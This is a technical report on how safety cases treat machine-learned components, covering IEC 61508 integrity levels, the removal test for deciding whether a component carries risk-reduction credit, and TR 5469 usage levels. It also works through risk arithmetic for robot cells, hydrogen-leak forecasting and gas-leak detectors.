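# Classifying Learned Safety Components as Protective Measures in Safety Cases for AI Systems

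## Safety functions, integrity levels and safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine, vehicle or piece of software is safe enough to use. Whoever writes one has to state which components the argument relies on. For example, a factory might guard a robot arm with a certified laser scanner that sweeps the surrounding floor and triggers a stop when someone steps into the swept area. The factory then mounts a camera above the cell and uses a neural network, trained on labelled pictures, to detect people in the image. The controller slows the arm whenever the network detects someone close by.

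The safety case relies on the camera if the argument would fail when the network misses a person. If the scanner alone reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the camera is extra protection and the argument holds even when the network misses someone. But suppose an engineer later shrinks the scanner's field because the camera covers that side of the cell, or lets the arm run faster, expecting the camera to slow it in time. The safety case now relies on the camera, even though the camera, the network and the wiring have not changed. The network therefore has to meet requirements that perhaps nobody had in mind when training it.

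### Hazards, demands and safety functions

The vocabulary for this question comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems which detect a dangerous situation and act on it. Its central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on the standard, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. Her example is a washing machine. The rotating drum and the water are hazards, the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs, and the result may be anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers. *Risk* takes in both how often such an event happens and what it leads to. For a hazardous event *i* she writes

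Riskᵢ = Fᵢ × Cᵢ

where Fᵢ is the frequency or probability of the event and Cᵢ the range of its possible consequences. No engineer can bring this to zero. Authorities, companies or society at large therefore set a level that they will accept, the *tolerable risk*, and the designer has to close the gap between that level and the risk of the unprotected machine.

A *safety function* closes part of the gap by bringing a system to a safe state, or keeping it in one, with respect to a named hazard. Each occasion when it must act is a *demand*. In the robot cell, the hazard is the moving arm, and a demand arises whenever someone steps into the swept area. The safety function is the stop, which includes the whole chain from the scanner through the controller to the brakes.

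The person detector is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A safety case for such a component consists of a claim, an argument and the evidence on which the argument rests. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. The claim could be that the report is always correct as long as some assumptions hold. If the component uses an infrared camera, one assumption is that the worker's body heat reaches the camera through their clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. If a worker wears an insulated jacket that blocks this heat, the argument fails even though the camera has no fault.

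### The two parts of an integrity level

The specification must specify both that the arm stops and how dependably it must do so. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for this purpose, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each level sets a numerical failure target and rules for how engineers develop the function.

The numerical target depends on how often the function has to act. If it has to act less than once a year on average (low-demand mode), the target is its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). If it has to act more often, or works continuously as part of normal operation, the target is its frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the bands as follows.

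| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A PFDavg of 0.005 lies in the SIL 2 band and allows one failure in 200 demands. Its reciprocal, 200, is the *risk reduction factor*. The right-hand column applies to a robot cell because people walk up to it many times a shift. In that column, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A function that may fail more than once in ten demands falls below the scale. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and operate anything that dependable, though many railway signalling functions reach it.

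Lundteigen also points out that the integrity level belongs to a specific safety function, not to the equipment. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 camera" can only mean that the camera is fit for use in a SIL 2 function.

Machinery builders often instead use the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849, which runs from a to e. Car makers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of ISO 26262, which runs from A to D. The section on industrial robots and machinery explains how to determine the PL, and the section on road vehicles covers the ASIL.

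The development rules exist because the failure target covers only some of the ways a function can fail. It covers random hardware faults, such as a relay welding shut or a sensor burning out, and an engineer with failure records for the part can estimate how often these will happen. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification or design. It is present in every copy of the product and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions recur. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, which ended in an explosion about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Software carried over from Ariane 4 had converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer too small to hold it, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software on the same kind of data and had already shut down one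 data cycle earlier, for the same reason.

Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and Carrone concludes that methods built for random failures cannot determine its reliability. Developers must therefore follow rules that become stricter as the integrity level rises. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, documentation of each development step is mandatory at every level, but its required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Automated checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, which means that a developer who leaves it out must explain why.

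Under the draft third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the probability of systematic failures is in general impossible to quantify, but by convention a developer may treat the failure target as achieved once the function meets all the requirements of the standard. Carrone argues that the prescribed processes reflect value judgements about good practice. In his view, following them raises confidence but does not guarantee the integrity level, and even if it did lead to that level, nobody could prove it. If he is right, the failure figure in a safety case is only as reliable as the requirements used to justify it.

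### Why the rules are the harder part for trained models

A manufacturer with plenty of representative test data might make a fair case that a neural network meets a modest target for failure on demand, but the development rules would still be an obstacle. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate of models for common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures, and compare this with the SIL 4 target. That comparison is harsh, because the same range overlaps the low-demand bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the figures date from 2022. One misclassified picture is also not yet a failure on demand, because a camera takes many pictures of someone who walks up to the arm. The extra pictures help less than one would hope, since whatever hid the person in the first may well hide them in the next.

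Lundteigen explains where a trained model falls short of what IEC 61508 requires of safety software. The software needs a correct specification, but a model's specification is only implicit in its training data. It must be free of design faults, which engineers normally look for by reviewing the code, but they can learn little about what a network will do from its code. The software must also be simple enough for engineers to verify in full and must perform as specified on every demand.

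The underlying problem is the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify the correct functioning of a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model interpolates sensibly, which it sometimes fails to do. Researchers found, for example, that a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence for bears. In the robot cell, the training pictures may include nobody kneeling behind a pallet. The network may then miss every kneeling fitter, and a second camera with the same network would probably miss him too, much as the backup unit failed on Ariane 5. A detector trained in one factory and installed in another may also face conditions it was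 not developed for, as the Ariane 4 software did when it was reused on Ariane 5.

Readings differ on how strictly the current edition excludes such components. Lundteigen reads the 2010 text as not permitting artificial intelligence. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, found it less strict about fault correction, for which the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it at SIL 1. This narrow provision does not help a detector that cannot satisfy the other rules.

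Adler and Klaes doubt that standards committees can write workable new tables of development steps and measures for machine learning. A measure listed for AI at SIL 2 should be as effective as the traditional measures at SIL 2, but the standards have never defined how effective those are, so committees have no benchmark for the new measures. Adler and Klaes would instead have each manufacturer argue in an assurance case (the general term for a safety case) that its chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system.

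The history of programmable controllers gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Lundteigen recounts that when they arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted them because software was less transparent than hardwired relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and the methods for checking it were immature. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to use such controllers safely. The precedent is limited, though, because a conventional program has an explicit specification to check it against. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into classes. It applies directly to class I, but to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027.

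### Risk reduction in machinery and the term "protective measure"

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, sets the order in which designers of machinery reduce risk. They first make the design itself safer. Adler and Klaes give the examples of avoiding sharp edges and fitting a less powerful engine, which limits how hard a moving part can hit someone. If a hazard remains, the designer adds technical protection, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown. If that protection relies on electronics or software, a functional safety standard like IEC 61508 applies to it. Last, the designer informs users about the remaining risk, for instance with warning signs, but these cannot replace a barrier that the designer could have fitted.

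This order also helps explain why people want a trained detector near a robot. A collaborative robot, which shares its workspace with people, is safer if its design limits the speed and force of its gripper, but it also does less work. Technical protection that limits the speed only when a person is close restores much of the lost output. This protection has to distinguish between situations, and the finer the distinctions, the stronger the case for a trained model.

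In ISO 12100, "protective measure" covers anything a designer or user does that is meant to reduce risk, such as rounding an edge or putting up a warning sign. Becker and colleagues use the narrower phrase "technical protective measures" for the middle step. The camera above the robot cell would count under either usage, whether or not anyone relied on it, so neither usage helps to decide what a safety case depends on.

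From here on, a *protective measure* is a component whose risk reduction the safety case relies on, and which must therefore meet a stated integrity requirement. A *risk reducer* is a component that may lower the risk in practice but that the case does not rely on. A component's *credit* is the amount of risk reduction the case claims for it. The laser scanner has credit from the start, and the camera gains credit only when somebody shrinks the scanner's field.

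## How functional safety standards decide a component's role

Engineers decide whether a component is a protective measure by following steps that IEC 61508 prescribes for the whole machine or plant. They estimate the risk without any protection, compare it with the tolerable risk, and divide the required risk reduction among the available measures. A team that later adds a camera or a forecasting program has to repeat these steps to find out whether its safety case relies on the addition.

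### The removal test

IEC 61508 starts from the *equipment under control*, the machine or plant that holds the hazards. Lundteigen emphasises that this excludes safety systems, because engineers add those only after they have assessed the hazards. The first risk estimate therefore covers the equipment and its ordinary control system, with nothing else to stop an accident. In one of her examples, a tank separates gas from liquid. About once a year, a control valve at its outlet closes unexpectedly, and the pressure rises until the tank may burst.

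Engineers then compare this estimate with the tolerable risk. Offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. They typically apply a limit ten times stricter to each single event that could cause the loss. British law adds the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". If a risk is neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable, a company must keep adding measures until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company may therefore have to install a component even when the estimated risk already meets the limit, but this requirement alone does not justify crediting the component with reducing risk.

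For the tank, Lundteigen assumes that the accident may happen at most once in 1,000 years, so the measures together must make it 1,000 times rarer. She allocates a factor of 100 to an electronic function that closes the inlet and a factor of 10 to a mechanical relief valve. The two factors multiply only if the measures fail independently of each other. If two electronic functions read the same pressure transmitter, for example, a stuck transmitter disables both. The measures must also be independent of whatever caused the demand. If the outlet valve closed because its controller failed, that controller cannot count as protection against the result.

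With these figures, an engineer can find any component's role by repeating the calculation without it. Without the relief valve, the tank bursts once in 100 years, which is ten times too often, so the valve is a protective measure. The plant might also add a neural network that predicts pressure surges from flow readings and warns the operators. Without the network, the calculated rate is still once in 1,000 years, so the network is a risk reducer, however good its predictions are.

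The engineer has to remove the component's effect from every figure it has influenced, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the network has been running for years, and the estimate of one pressure rise a year comes from plant records of that period. Operators warned by the network may have prevented nine others each year. If so, the inlet function and the relief valve would face ten demands a year without the network, and the tank would burst once in 100 years. The estimate of one pressure rise a year therefore already includes an undocumented credit of 10 for the network.

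A missing component also has different effects from one that gives wrong output. Operators watch the gauges as they did before if the network is switched off, but they may look away if it wrongly predicts steady pressure. If the network can send commands to the pumps, it may also cause a pressure rise by itself. The engineer therefore has to repeat the calculation with the component absent and with the worst output it could produce. A component that passes only the first check has no credit, but it still needs requirements that stop it from doing damage.

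### Safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures

IEC 61508 has two categories of its own that are easily confused with protective measures and risk reducers. The first is the *safety-related system*, a designated system that carries out the safety functions the equipment needs and that its designers intend to achieve the necessary integrity, alone or together with other measures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) repeats this definition from IEC 61508. The second is *other risk reduction measures*. After the allocation step, the standard's life cycle treats the two categories in separate phases.

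The inlet function and the relief valve differ mostly in technology. The inlet function belongs to a safety-related system because it works through electronics. The relief valve is an "other" measure because it is purely mechanical, and Lundteigen points out that giving it a SIL would make no sense, since functional safety standards do not cover the design of such equipment. Yet the safety argument for the tank depends on both. A measure that the argument does not depend on may appear in neither category, because nobody has allocated any risk reduction to it.

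A learned component runs on electronics, so once a safety case credits it with reducing risk, it falls under the rules for safety-related systems. A designer could try to avoid those rules by using the category of "other risk reduction measures", which includes non-technical measures such as an operator following a procedure. The designer could list "operator closes the valve after a warning" as an organisational measure and omit that a neural network produces the warning. A safety case should not do this. If it relies on the operator's action, and the operator relies on the warning, it also relies on the network.

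Control systems can also fall within the scope of functional safety. In a process plant, the control system keeps production running, and separate safety systems act when it fails. But in many machines and in railway signalling, as Lundteigen notes, safety depends on control functions that operate all the time. These functions are within scope even though they are also part of normal operation.

### Protection layers and the factor-of-10 limit

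IEC 61511 is the version of these rules for plant owners and engineering companies in the process industry. Analysts in that industry use the concept of an *independent protection layer*, which is a device, system or action that can stop the accident on its own, whatever started the sequence and whether or not the other layers work. The safety functions and the relief valve on Lundteigen's tank can each be such a layer.

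The ordinary control system may also count, but according to Lundteigen, analysts may enter a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for it, which is a risk reduction factor of 10. If the control system caused the problem or cannot help correct it, they enter 1, which gives it no credit.

The limit comes from the integrity scale, where the SIL 1 band starts at 0.1. The ordinary control system was not developed to the rules of any level, so there is no basis for claiming that it is more dependable than the least dependable function that was. Plant records of the controller catching 99 of the last 100 disturbances would not justify a factor of 100, because a software fault may appear only under conditions that have not yet occurred.

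This limit applies to a learned component in a process plant unless someone develops it to an integrity level. For a trained controller that steadies the tank's pressure, the plant could claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10, and nothing for disturbances the controller caused. It could not claim 10 for each of two trained functions on the same controller, because a controller failure would disable both. The factor of 10 is only a cap, and the plant still needs evidence that the component achieves the reduction claimed.

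### Components relied on for less than SIL 1

The cap allows components that the argument needs but for which no SIL exists. Suppose the tank had no relief valve and needed a total factor of 500. The inlet function provides 100, and the plant proposes to get the remaining factor of 5 from the neural network and the operators who respond to its warnings. They would have to prevent four out of five accidents that the inlet function fails to prevent.

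The safety argument fails without the network, so the network is a protective measure. Its failure target is one in five demands (0.2). Because this is outside the SIL 1 band, IEC 61508 supplies no table of development rules for the network. It still needs requirements, and the safety case itself has to set them: the failure target, the time operators need to respond, independence from the inlet function's sensors, regular tests, and a ban on retraining the network without repeating the assessment.

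The ordinary control system is a precedent for credit without a SIL, but a weak one for a warning system. A control loop runs all day, and plant staff usually notice when it stops. A network that should give a warning once a year can be useless for months before anyone finds out.

It is often better to remove the need to treat the network as a protective measure. A factor of 500 is a PFDavg of 0.002, still within the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen already assigns the inlet function SIL 2 at a factor of 100, because she picks the stricter level when a value falls on the boundary. The plant might therefore reach 500 with the same function by testing it more often or adding a second transmitter. The network would then be a risk reducer again.

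### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

None of these rules mention AI, but the ISO/IEC report quoted above for its definitions, usually called TR 5469, does. An international committee for AI standards wrote it with experts who maintain IEC 61508, and it appeared in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says the distinction between guidance and requirements matters less outside the standards world, because courts and other organisations take any IEC document as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done.

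The core of the report is a two-axis classification. The first axis, *usage level*, describes how the AI relates to a safety function. The table gives the six levels with examples from the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A person detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for signs of dirt on the laser scanner's window and notifies maintenance |
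| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | An offline program learns stopping distances from test runs, and the controller uses them to decide when to stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision-making | A program suggests test cases, which engineers review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network sounds a chime when someone walks towards the cell, so that fewer people set off the scanner |
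| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | A network counts finished parts on a separate computer that cannot send anything to the robot |

Levels C and A1 largely indicate whether an AI component has credit. Level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk", which is close to a definition of a risk reducer. At A1, the AI normally has credit. The camera that slows the robot arm starts at level C and moves to A1 when an engineer shrinks the scanner's field because the camera is there.

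A component's role is less clear from an A2 classification. According to a note in the report, the evaluation can change with the role of a diagnostic function, which may be critical to safety or one minor contributor among many. The network has credit if the safety case assumes that it finds nine out of ten dirty windows, but not if the case relies only on technicians cleaning the window every morning. The removal test needs some adaptation for B1 and B2, because an engineer cannot remove a tool whose work is already in the product. The engineer can instead ask whether the argument would still hold if the tool had made a mistake. The answer depends on how thoroughly someone checked the tool's output.

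The second axis is the *technology class*. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, they cannot identify such methods. One component may contain parts in different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network on a chip can be class I because engineers can review them like any other code, while the trained model is more likely class II or III.

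Level and class together determine what the developer must do. For class I, existing standards apply at every level. For class II at levels A1 to C, the developer must assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" from existing risk reduction concepts and the report's chapters on AI properties, testing, architecture and processes. For class III at those levels, the report concludes that no adequate set of methods was known when it appeared. At level D, existing concepts are sufficient for every class. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning after the product goes into use.

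For class II, developers can use the three-stage method that is central to Egawa and Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022). The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing to produce an output. At each stage the developer names the desired properties, then the methods for obtaining them, then the criteria for accepting the result. For these criteria, Egawa and Mariani list measures for single pixels, single images, sequences of images and whole datasets. A measure for sequences is the most relevant to the person detector, because the network must notice a person in time during an approach.

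KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, criticised the scheme while it was still a draft. Its paper *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objects that the classes depend only on compliance with existing or future standards, not on features of the technology. This is somewhat circular, because a model is class II if suitable extra requirements exist, and the table then prescribes such requirements for class II. Someone therefore has to determine whether suitable requirements exist for a particular network before they can assign its class.

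KAN's other objection is that the usage levels do not reflect how much risk the whole system poses. A network that decides on a protective stop is at A1 whether a failure would bruise a hand or kill someone, and whether it must reduce risk by a factor of 5 or 5,000. The usage level alone therefore cannot replace an integrity requirement. This is less of a defect if engineers read the usage level alongside the SIL, which reflects the size of the required risk reduction. TR 5469 makes the required level of safety independent of whether a system uses AI.

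Ladkin doubts that the report's picture of AI is general enough. He reads the report as treating AI as a store of learned knowledge (the model) that a conventional algorithm queries, for instance to get a prediction. He contrasts this with adaptive flight control. After a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls in 1989 and crashed at Sioux City, NASA built a system that let pilots fly an MD-11 using differential engine thrust alone. A neural network turned the pilots' usual commands into thrust commands and kept adapting during flight. Nothing in the system queried the network for a prediction.

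The report mentions prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges, so his objection may be partly about terminology. But the NASA network also fits the classification table badly. It keeps learning in flight, which only level D allows, and a network that commands the engines cannot be classified as level D.

### A hydrogen leak forecaster at level D

The advantages of level D give developers a reason to aim for it. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, propose an aid for operators who transfer compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship's tank. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless and burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. If it leaks into the enclosed space around the tank connections, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the concentration reaches 4%.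 A shutdown is costly and disrupts the operation, so operators would like to act sooner.

Existing sensors show only the current gas concentration, and a physical simulation of the gas flow takes hours. The proposed aid produces a forecast within seconds. A group of small neural networks first estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a margin of uncertainty for each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. In tests, the estimated leak rate was off by 0.052 grams per second on average and the forecast concentration by about 0.018, while the sensors were precise to ±0.01. The data came from an open-ended rectangular channel because the researchers knew of no open dataset for a ship's tank connection space.

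Flehmig and colleagues place the aid at level D. A conventional logic controller performs the emergency shutdown and does not depend on the aid, which only informs the people in the control room. An input guard checks the format, range and integrity of the sensor data before it reaches the models. A monitoring component looks for unfamiliar inputs and unusual internal behaviour, and a human supervisor can override the output. The design uses two patterns from TR 5469, a supervisor that limits what the AI may do and redundant models. It leaves out a third, a conventional backup, because the aid is not a safety function. The researchers argue that faults in the guard or the monitor might lead to unnecessary action but would not compromise safety.

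The removal test supports the main conclusion. Without the aid, the shutdown still occurs at the lower limit, so a safety case that relies on the shutdown alone still holds, and the aid is a risk reducer.

However, level D also requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function. The aid's purpose is to get operators to act before the gas reaches the limit, so that the shutdown has to act less often. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique "that increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". On this wording, the aid belongs at level C.

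One can defend level D by reading "impact on the safety function" narrowly. The aid may change how often the shutdown controller has to act, but it cannot change the controller's program, trigger point or probability of failure on demand. That is a sensible engineering distinction, and it may be the one that matters for the shutdown itself. But it is hard to reconcile with the example at level C, because a change in the demand rate does not affect the safety system's ability to respond either.

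Flehmig and colleagues' description of the aid as "part of the safety-related system" but not of the safety function is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, it points to A2, the level for AI that is inside a safety-related system but makes no decisions. By "system" they probably mean the wider installation, including the operators and their displays. Under the IEC definition, a component is not part of the safety-related system if it neither carries out a required safety function nor contributes to the necessary integrity.

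If the models were placed at level C instead of D, they could not go on learning during operation. Flehmig and colleagues count such learning as a possible benefit of level D in complex environments, though they leave the updating component out of their design. At level C, the developer would also need a set of requirements for the models if they are class II. The input guard, the monitor and the uncertainty margins would probably meet many of these requirements. If an assessor put the models in class III, the developer would have no accepted way to use them at level C.

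Either classification depends on how people use the aid. Operators can also trigger the emergency shutdown manually. If a safety case relies on them to do so before the automatic trigger acts, a falsely reassuring forecast could delay them. The forecaster's failure would then be critical to the acceptable risk, and the forecaster would no longer qualify even for level C. Designers could also reintroduce the hidden credit from the tank example if they set the shutdown system's integrity level from the number of demands it faces with the aid running.

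In this design the aid and the shutdown can use the same sensors without harm to the shutdown, as long as the aid cannot disturb the signal. But a sensor that fails low would give both a false reading, so the aid could not later be credited as an independent protection layer unless it had its own sensors.

### What IEC 61508 recommends about AI at SIL 2 and above

If the hydrogen aid or the person detector did have to carry credit, its developers would soon come across a widely repeated rule. According to the usual version, given in the chip maker Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. "Not recommended" is the counterpart of "highly recommended" and means that a developer who uses the technique anyway has to justify it.

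The entry is narrower than the blog post suggests. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists the techniques from the standard's table on software architecture, and the row is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The surrounding rows cover error-detecting codes, repeating a failed operation, falling back to reduced service and reconfiguring a system while it runs, so this row most plausibly refers to using AI to correct faults in a running system. A neural network that detects people does not do this. Becker and colleagues read the row the same way. TR 5469 adds that the row is under review for future editions.

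So the table contains no general recommendation against AI at SIL 2 and above. A trained detector still has to satisfy the other rows, which TR 5469 goes through one by one. Many apply to AI without difficulty, including error-detecting codes, performance testing and software version control. The rules on programming languages and coding standards suit the libraries that run a model but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Designing software to keep no internal state is not appropriate for AI, and formal proof works only for portions of the code.

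Developers must trace each safety need to a software requirement, which is difficult when the need is to detect every pedestrian. Someone has to define what a pedestrian can look like, including, in the report's example, a person in a wheelchair. Sensor standards for machinery partly avoid this problem by breaking person detection down into measurable functions, in which a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can test these functions whatever technology produces the value, but the tests cover only part of the task for a detector that has to recognise people from their overall appearance.

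### ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

The standards bodies are now trying to supply the missing requirements. When KAN commented on the draft of TR 5469, the revision of IEC 61508 was not going to cover AI. The 2025 draft of the third edition does, and it relies on ISO/IEC TS 22440 for class II software. TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469, which its drafters always intended as a basis for later specifications. TR 5469, as a technical report, could only provide information, but a technical specification can set requirements that developers must meet to claim compliance.

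TS 22440 is not finished. Flehmig and colleagues cite it as a committee draft, a stage at which national standards bodies still comment on the text, and its third part was at that stage in April 2026. If TS 22440 takes longer than the third edition of IEC 61508, due early in 2027, the new edition's rules for class II will refer to an unpublished specification. Until both are available, each developer has to put together the "appropriate set of requirements" that the classification table calls for and defend it to an assessor.

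British authorities normally accept conformity with standards as evidence that a well-established technology is safe, but where no standard exists, a developer can argue from first principles. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET, 2024) expects AI developers to need such arguments because their methods differ so much from those in the safety standards. It recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. For a trained component today, the cautious course is usually to have a conventional function provide all of the required risk reduction, as in the hydrogen design, and to add the AI on top of it.

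## Calculating how much risk reduction may be claimed

Whether a conventional function can provide all the necessary risk reduction by itself is a matter of arithmetic. The engineer takes the frequency of harm in the unprotected plant and multiplies it by the failure probability of each protection layer:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f₀ is the initiating frequency, p₁ is the probability that the first layer fails when a demand occurs, and each later p is the probability that a layer fails *given that all the earlier ones have failed*. The residual frequency, f, must not exceed the tolerable frequency. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the same product for the method that process plants commonly use. An engineer may enter each layer's ordinary failure probability only if the layers are independent in the way described for the separator tank.

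### A gas-leak example

Suppose a plant has a gas leak once in ten years, and every unstopped leak injures someone. Without protection, harm occurs 0.1 times a year. The tolerable frequency is 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. A conventional shutdown system, consisting of gas sensors, a logic controller and a valve, has a PFDavg of 0.002. The residual frequency is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 times a year, twice the tolerable frequency.

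The plant therefore adds an infrared camera and a neural network that is trained to recognise escaping gas and can close a second valve. In tests, this detector misses one leak in five. If its misses are independent of the shutdown's failures, the residual frequency falls to 0.0002 × 0.2 = 0.00004 and the plant meets its target. But if the detector misses 60% of the leaks that the shutdown fails to stop, the residual frequency is 0.0002 × 0.6 = 0.00012, which is above the target.

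The break-even point is 0.0001 / 0.0002 = 0.5, so the detector must stop at least half of the leaks that get past the shutdown. The safety case should therefore claim a credit of only 2, well below the limit of 10 for components without an integrity level.

| Shutdown PFDavg | Detector's miss rate when the shutdown has failed | Harm per year | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | no detector | 0.0002 | no |
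| 0.002 | 20% | 0.00004 | yes |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.0001 | just |
| 0.002 | 60% | 0.00012 | no |
| 0.0005 | no detector | 0.00005 | yes |

In the last row, a better shutdown meets the target alone, so the same detector is only a risk reducer.

### Average and conditional miss rates

A detector that misses only one leak in five overall can still miss 60% of the leaks that the shutdown misses. Suppose it misses 15% of leaks in calm weather and 65% in strong wind, which thins the gas until the camera can barely see it. If one leak in ten happens in strong wind, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.20. But wind also carries gas away from the shutdown's sensors. If nine in ten of the leaks that the shutdown misses happen in strong wind, the detector misses 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.60 of those. Even if the two layers fail independently on any given windy day, they are dependent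 overall because wind makes both worse.

A test of the detector alone would not reveal this. The shutdown would fail on about two of 1,000 leaks, and the detector's results on those two would barely change its average. An engineer who knows only the two average rates cannot rule out that the detector misses every leak the shutdown misses, in which case it deserves no credit.

This problem is also familiar in conventional equipment. Carrone notes that common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels together, usually account for most failures of redundant systems, and that channels built from different components are less vulnerable to them. Using different software in each channel helps less than one might expect. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) cites evidence that separately written programs tend to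 fail on similar inputs, for instance because of a flaw in their shared specification. The section on learned monitors covers measurements of such dependence between trained models.

To estimate the conditional rate, an engineer can list the causes of shutdown failure, then estimate each cause's share and how often the detector would fail when that cause is present. The wind calculation above is a short version of this method. The method takes more work than quoting a test result, but it shows where a design change would help. For example, a sensor closer to the likely leak points might remove most of the failures in strong wind.

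### Why recall on a test set is not PFDavg

Developers usually report a detector's *recall*, the share of the people, cars or leaks in a test set that it finds. Subtracting recall from 1 gives the share the detector misses, which is a different quantity from PFDavg and cannot simply be entered in its place.

PFDavg is an average unavailability. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a book chapter on software failure, explains it as the long-term share of time in which the equipment could not respond if a demand came. The typical cause is a hardware fault that nobody has noticed. The slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) accordingly list proof tests (regular checks that the function still works) and automatic diagnostics as things for which PFDavg takes credit. For a single component, Jahanian gives the formula

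PFD = λτ / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected faults and τ the time between proof tests. If the gas shutdown behaved like one such component, testing it every three months instead of once a year would reduce its PFDavg from 0.002 to 0.0005, and the plant would not need the detector.

Proof tests are much less useful for the detector. A technician can find a dead camera, but a network that does not recognise thin gas clouds will miss them even if it was tested recently. The chapter therefore gives software failure a separate probability that is the same for every demand. If a detector is out of order 1% of the time and misses 20% of leaks when it is working, it misses 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 20.8% of leaks overall.

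Recall has several defects even as an estimate of that constant probability. One is that a test set usually counts pictures, whereas a demand is one leak. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a self-driving car's monitor, which allows or blocks each planned manoeuvre. The paper counts each of the monitor's decisions as one demand, not each camera or lidar sample.

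Assuming that missed detections are independent can greatly overstate risk reduction. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 20% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would be far beyond SIL 4, but it is not credible. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, contrary to what standard tracking models assume.

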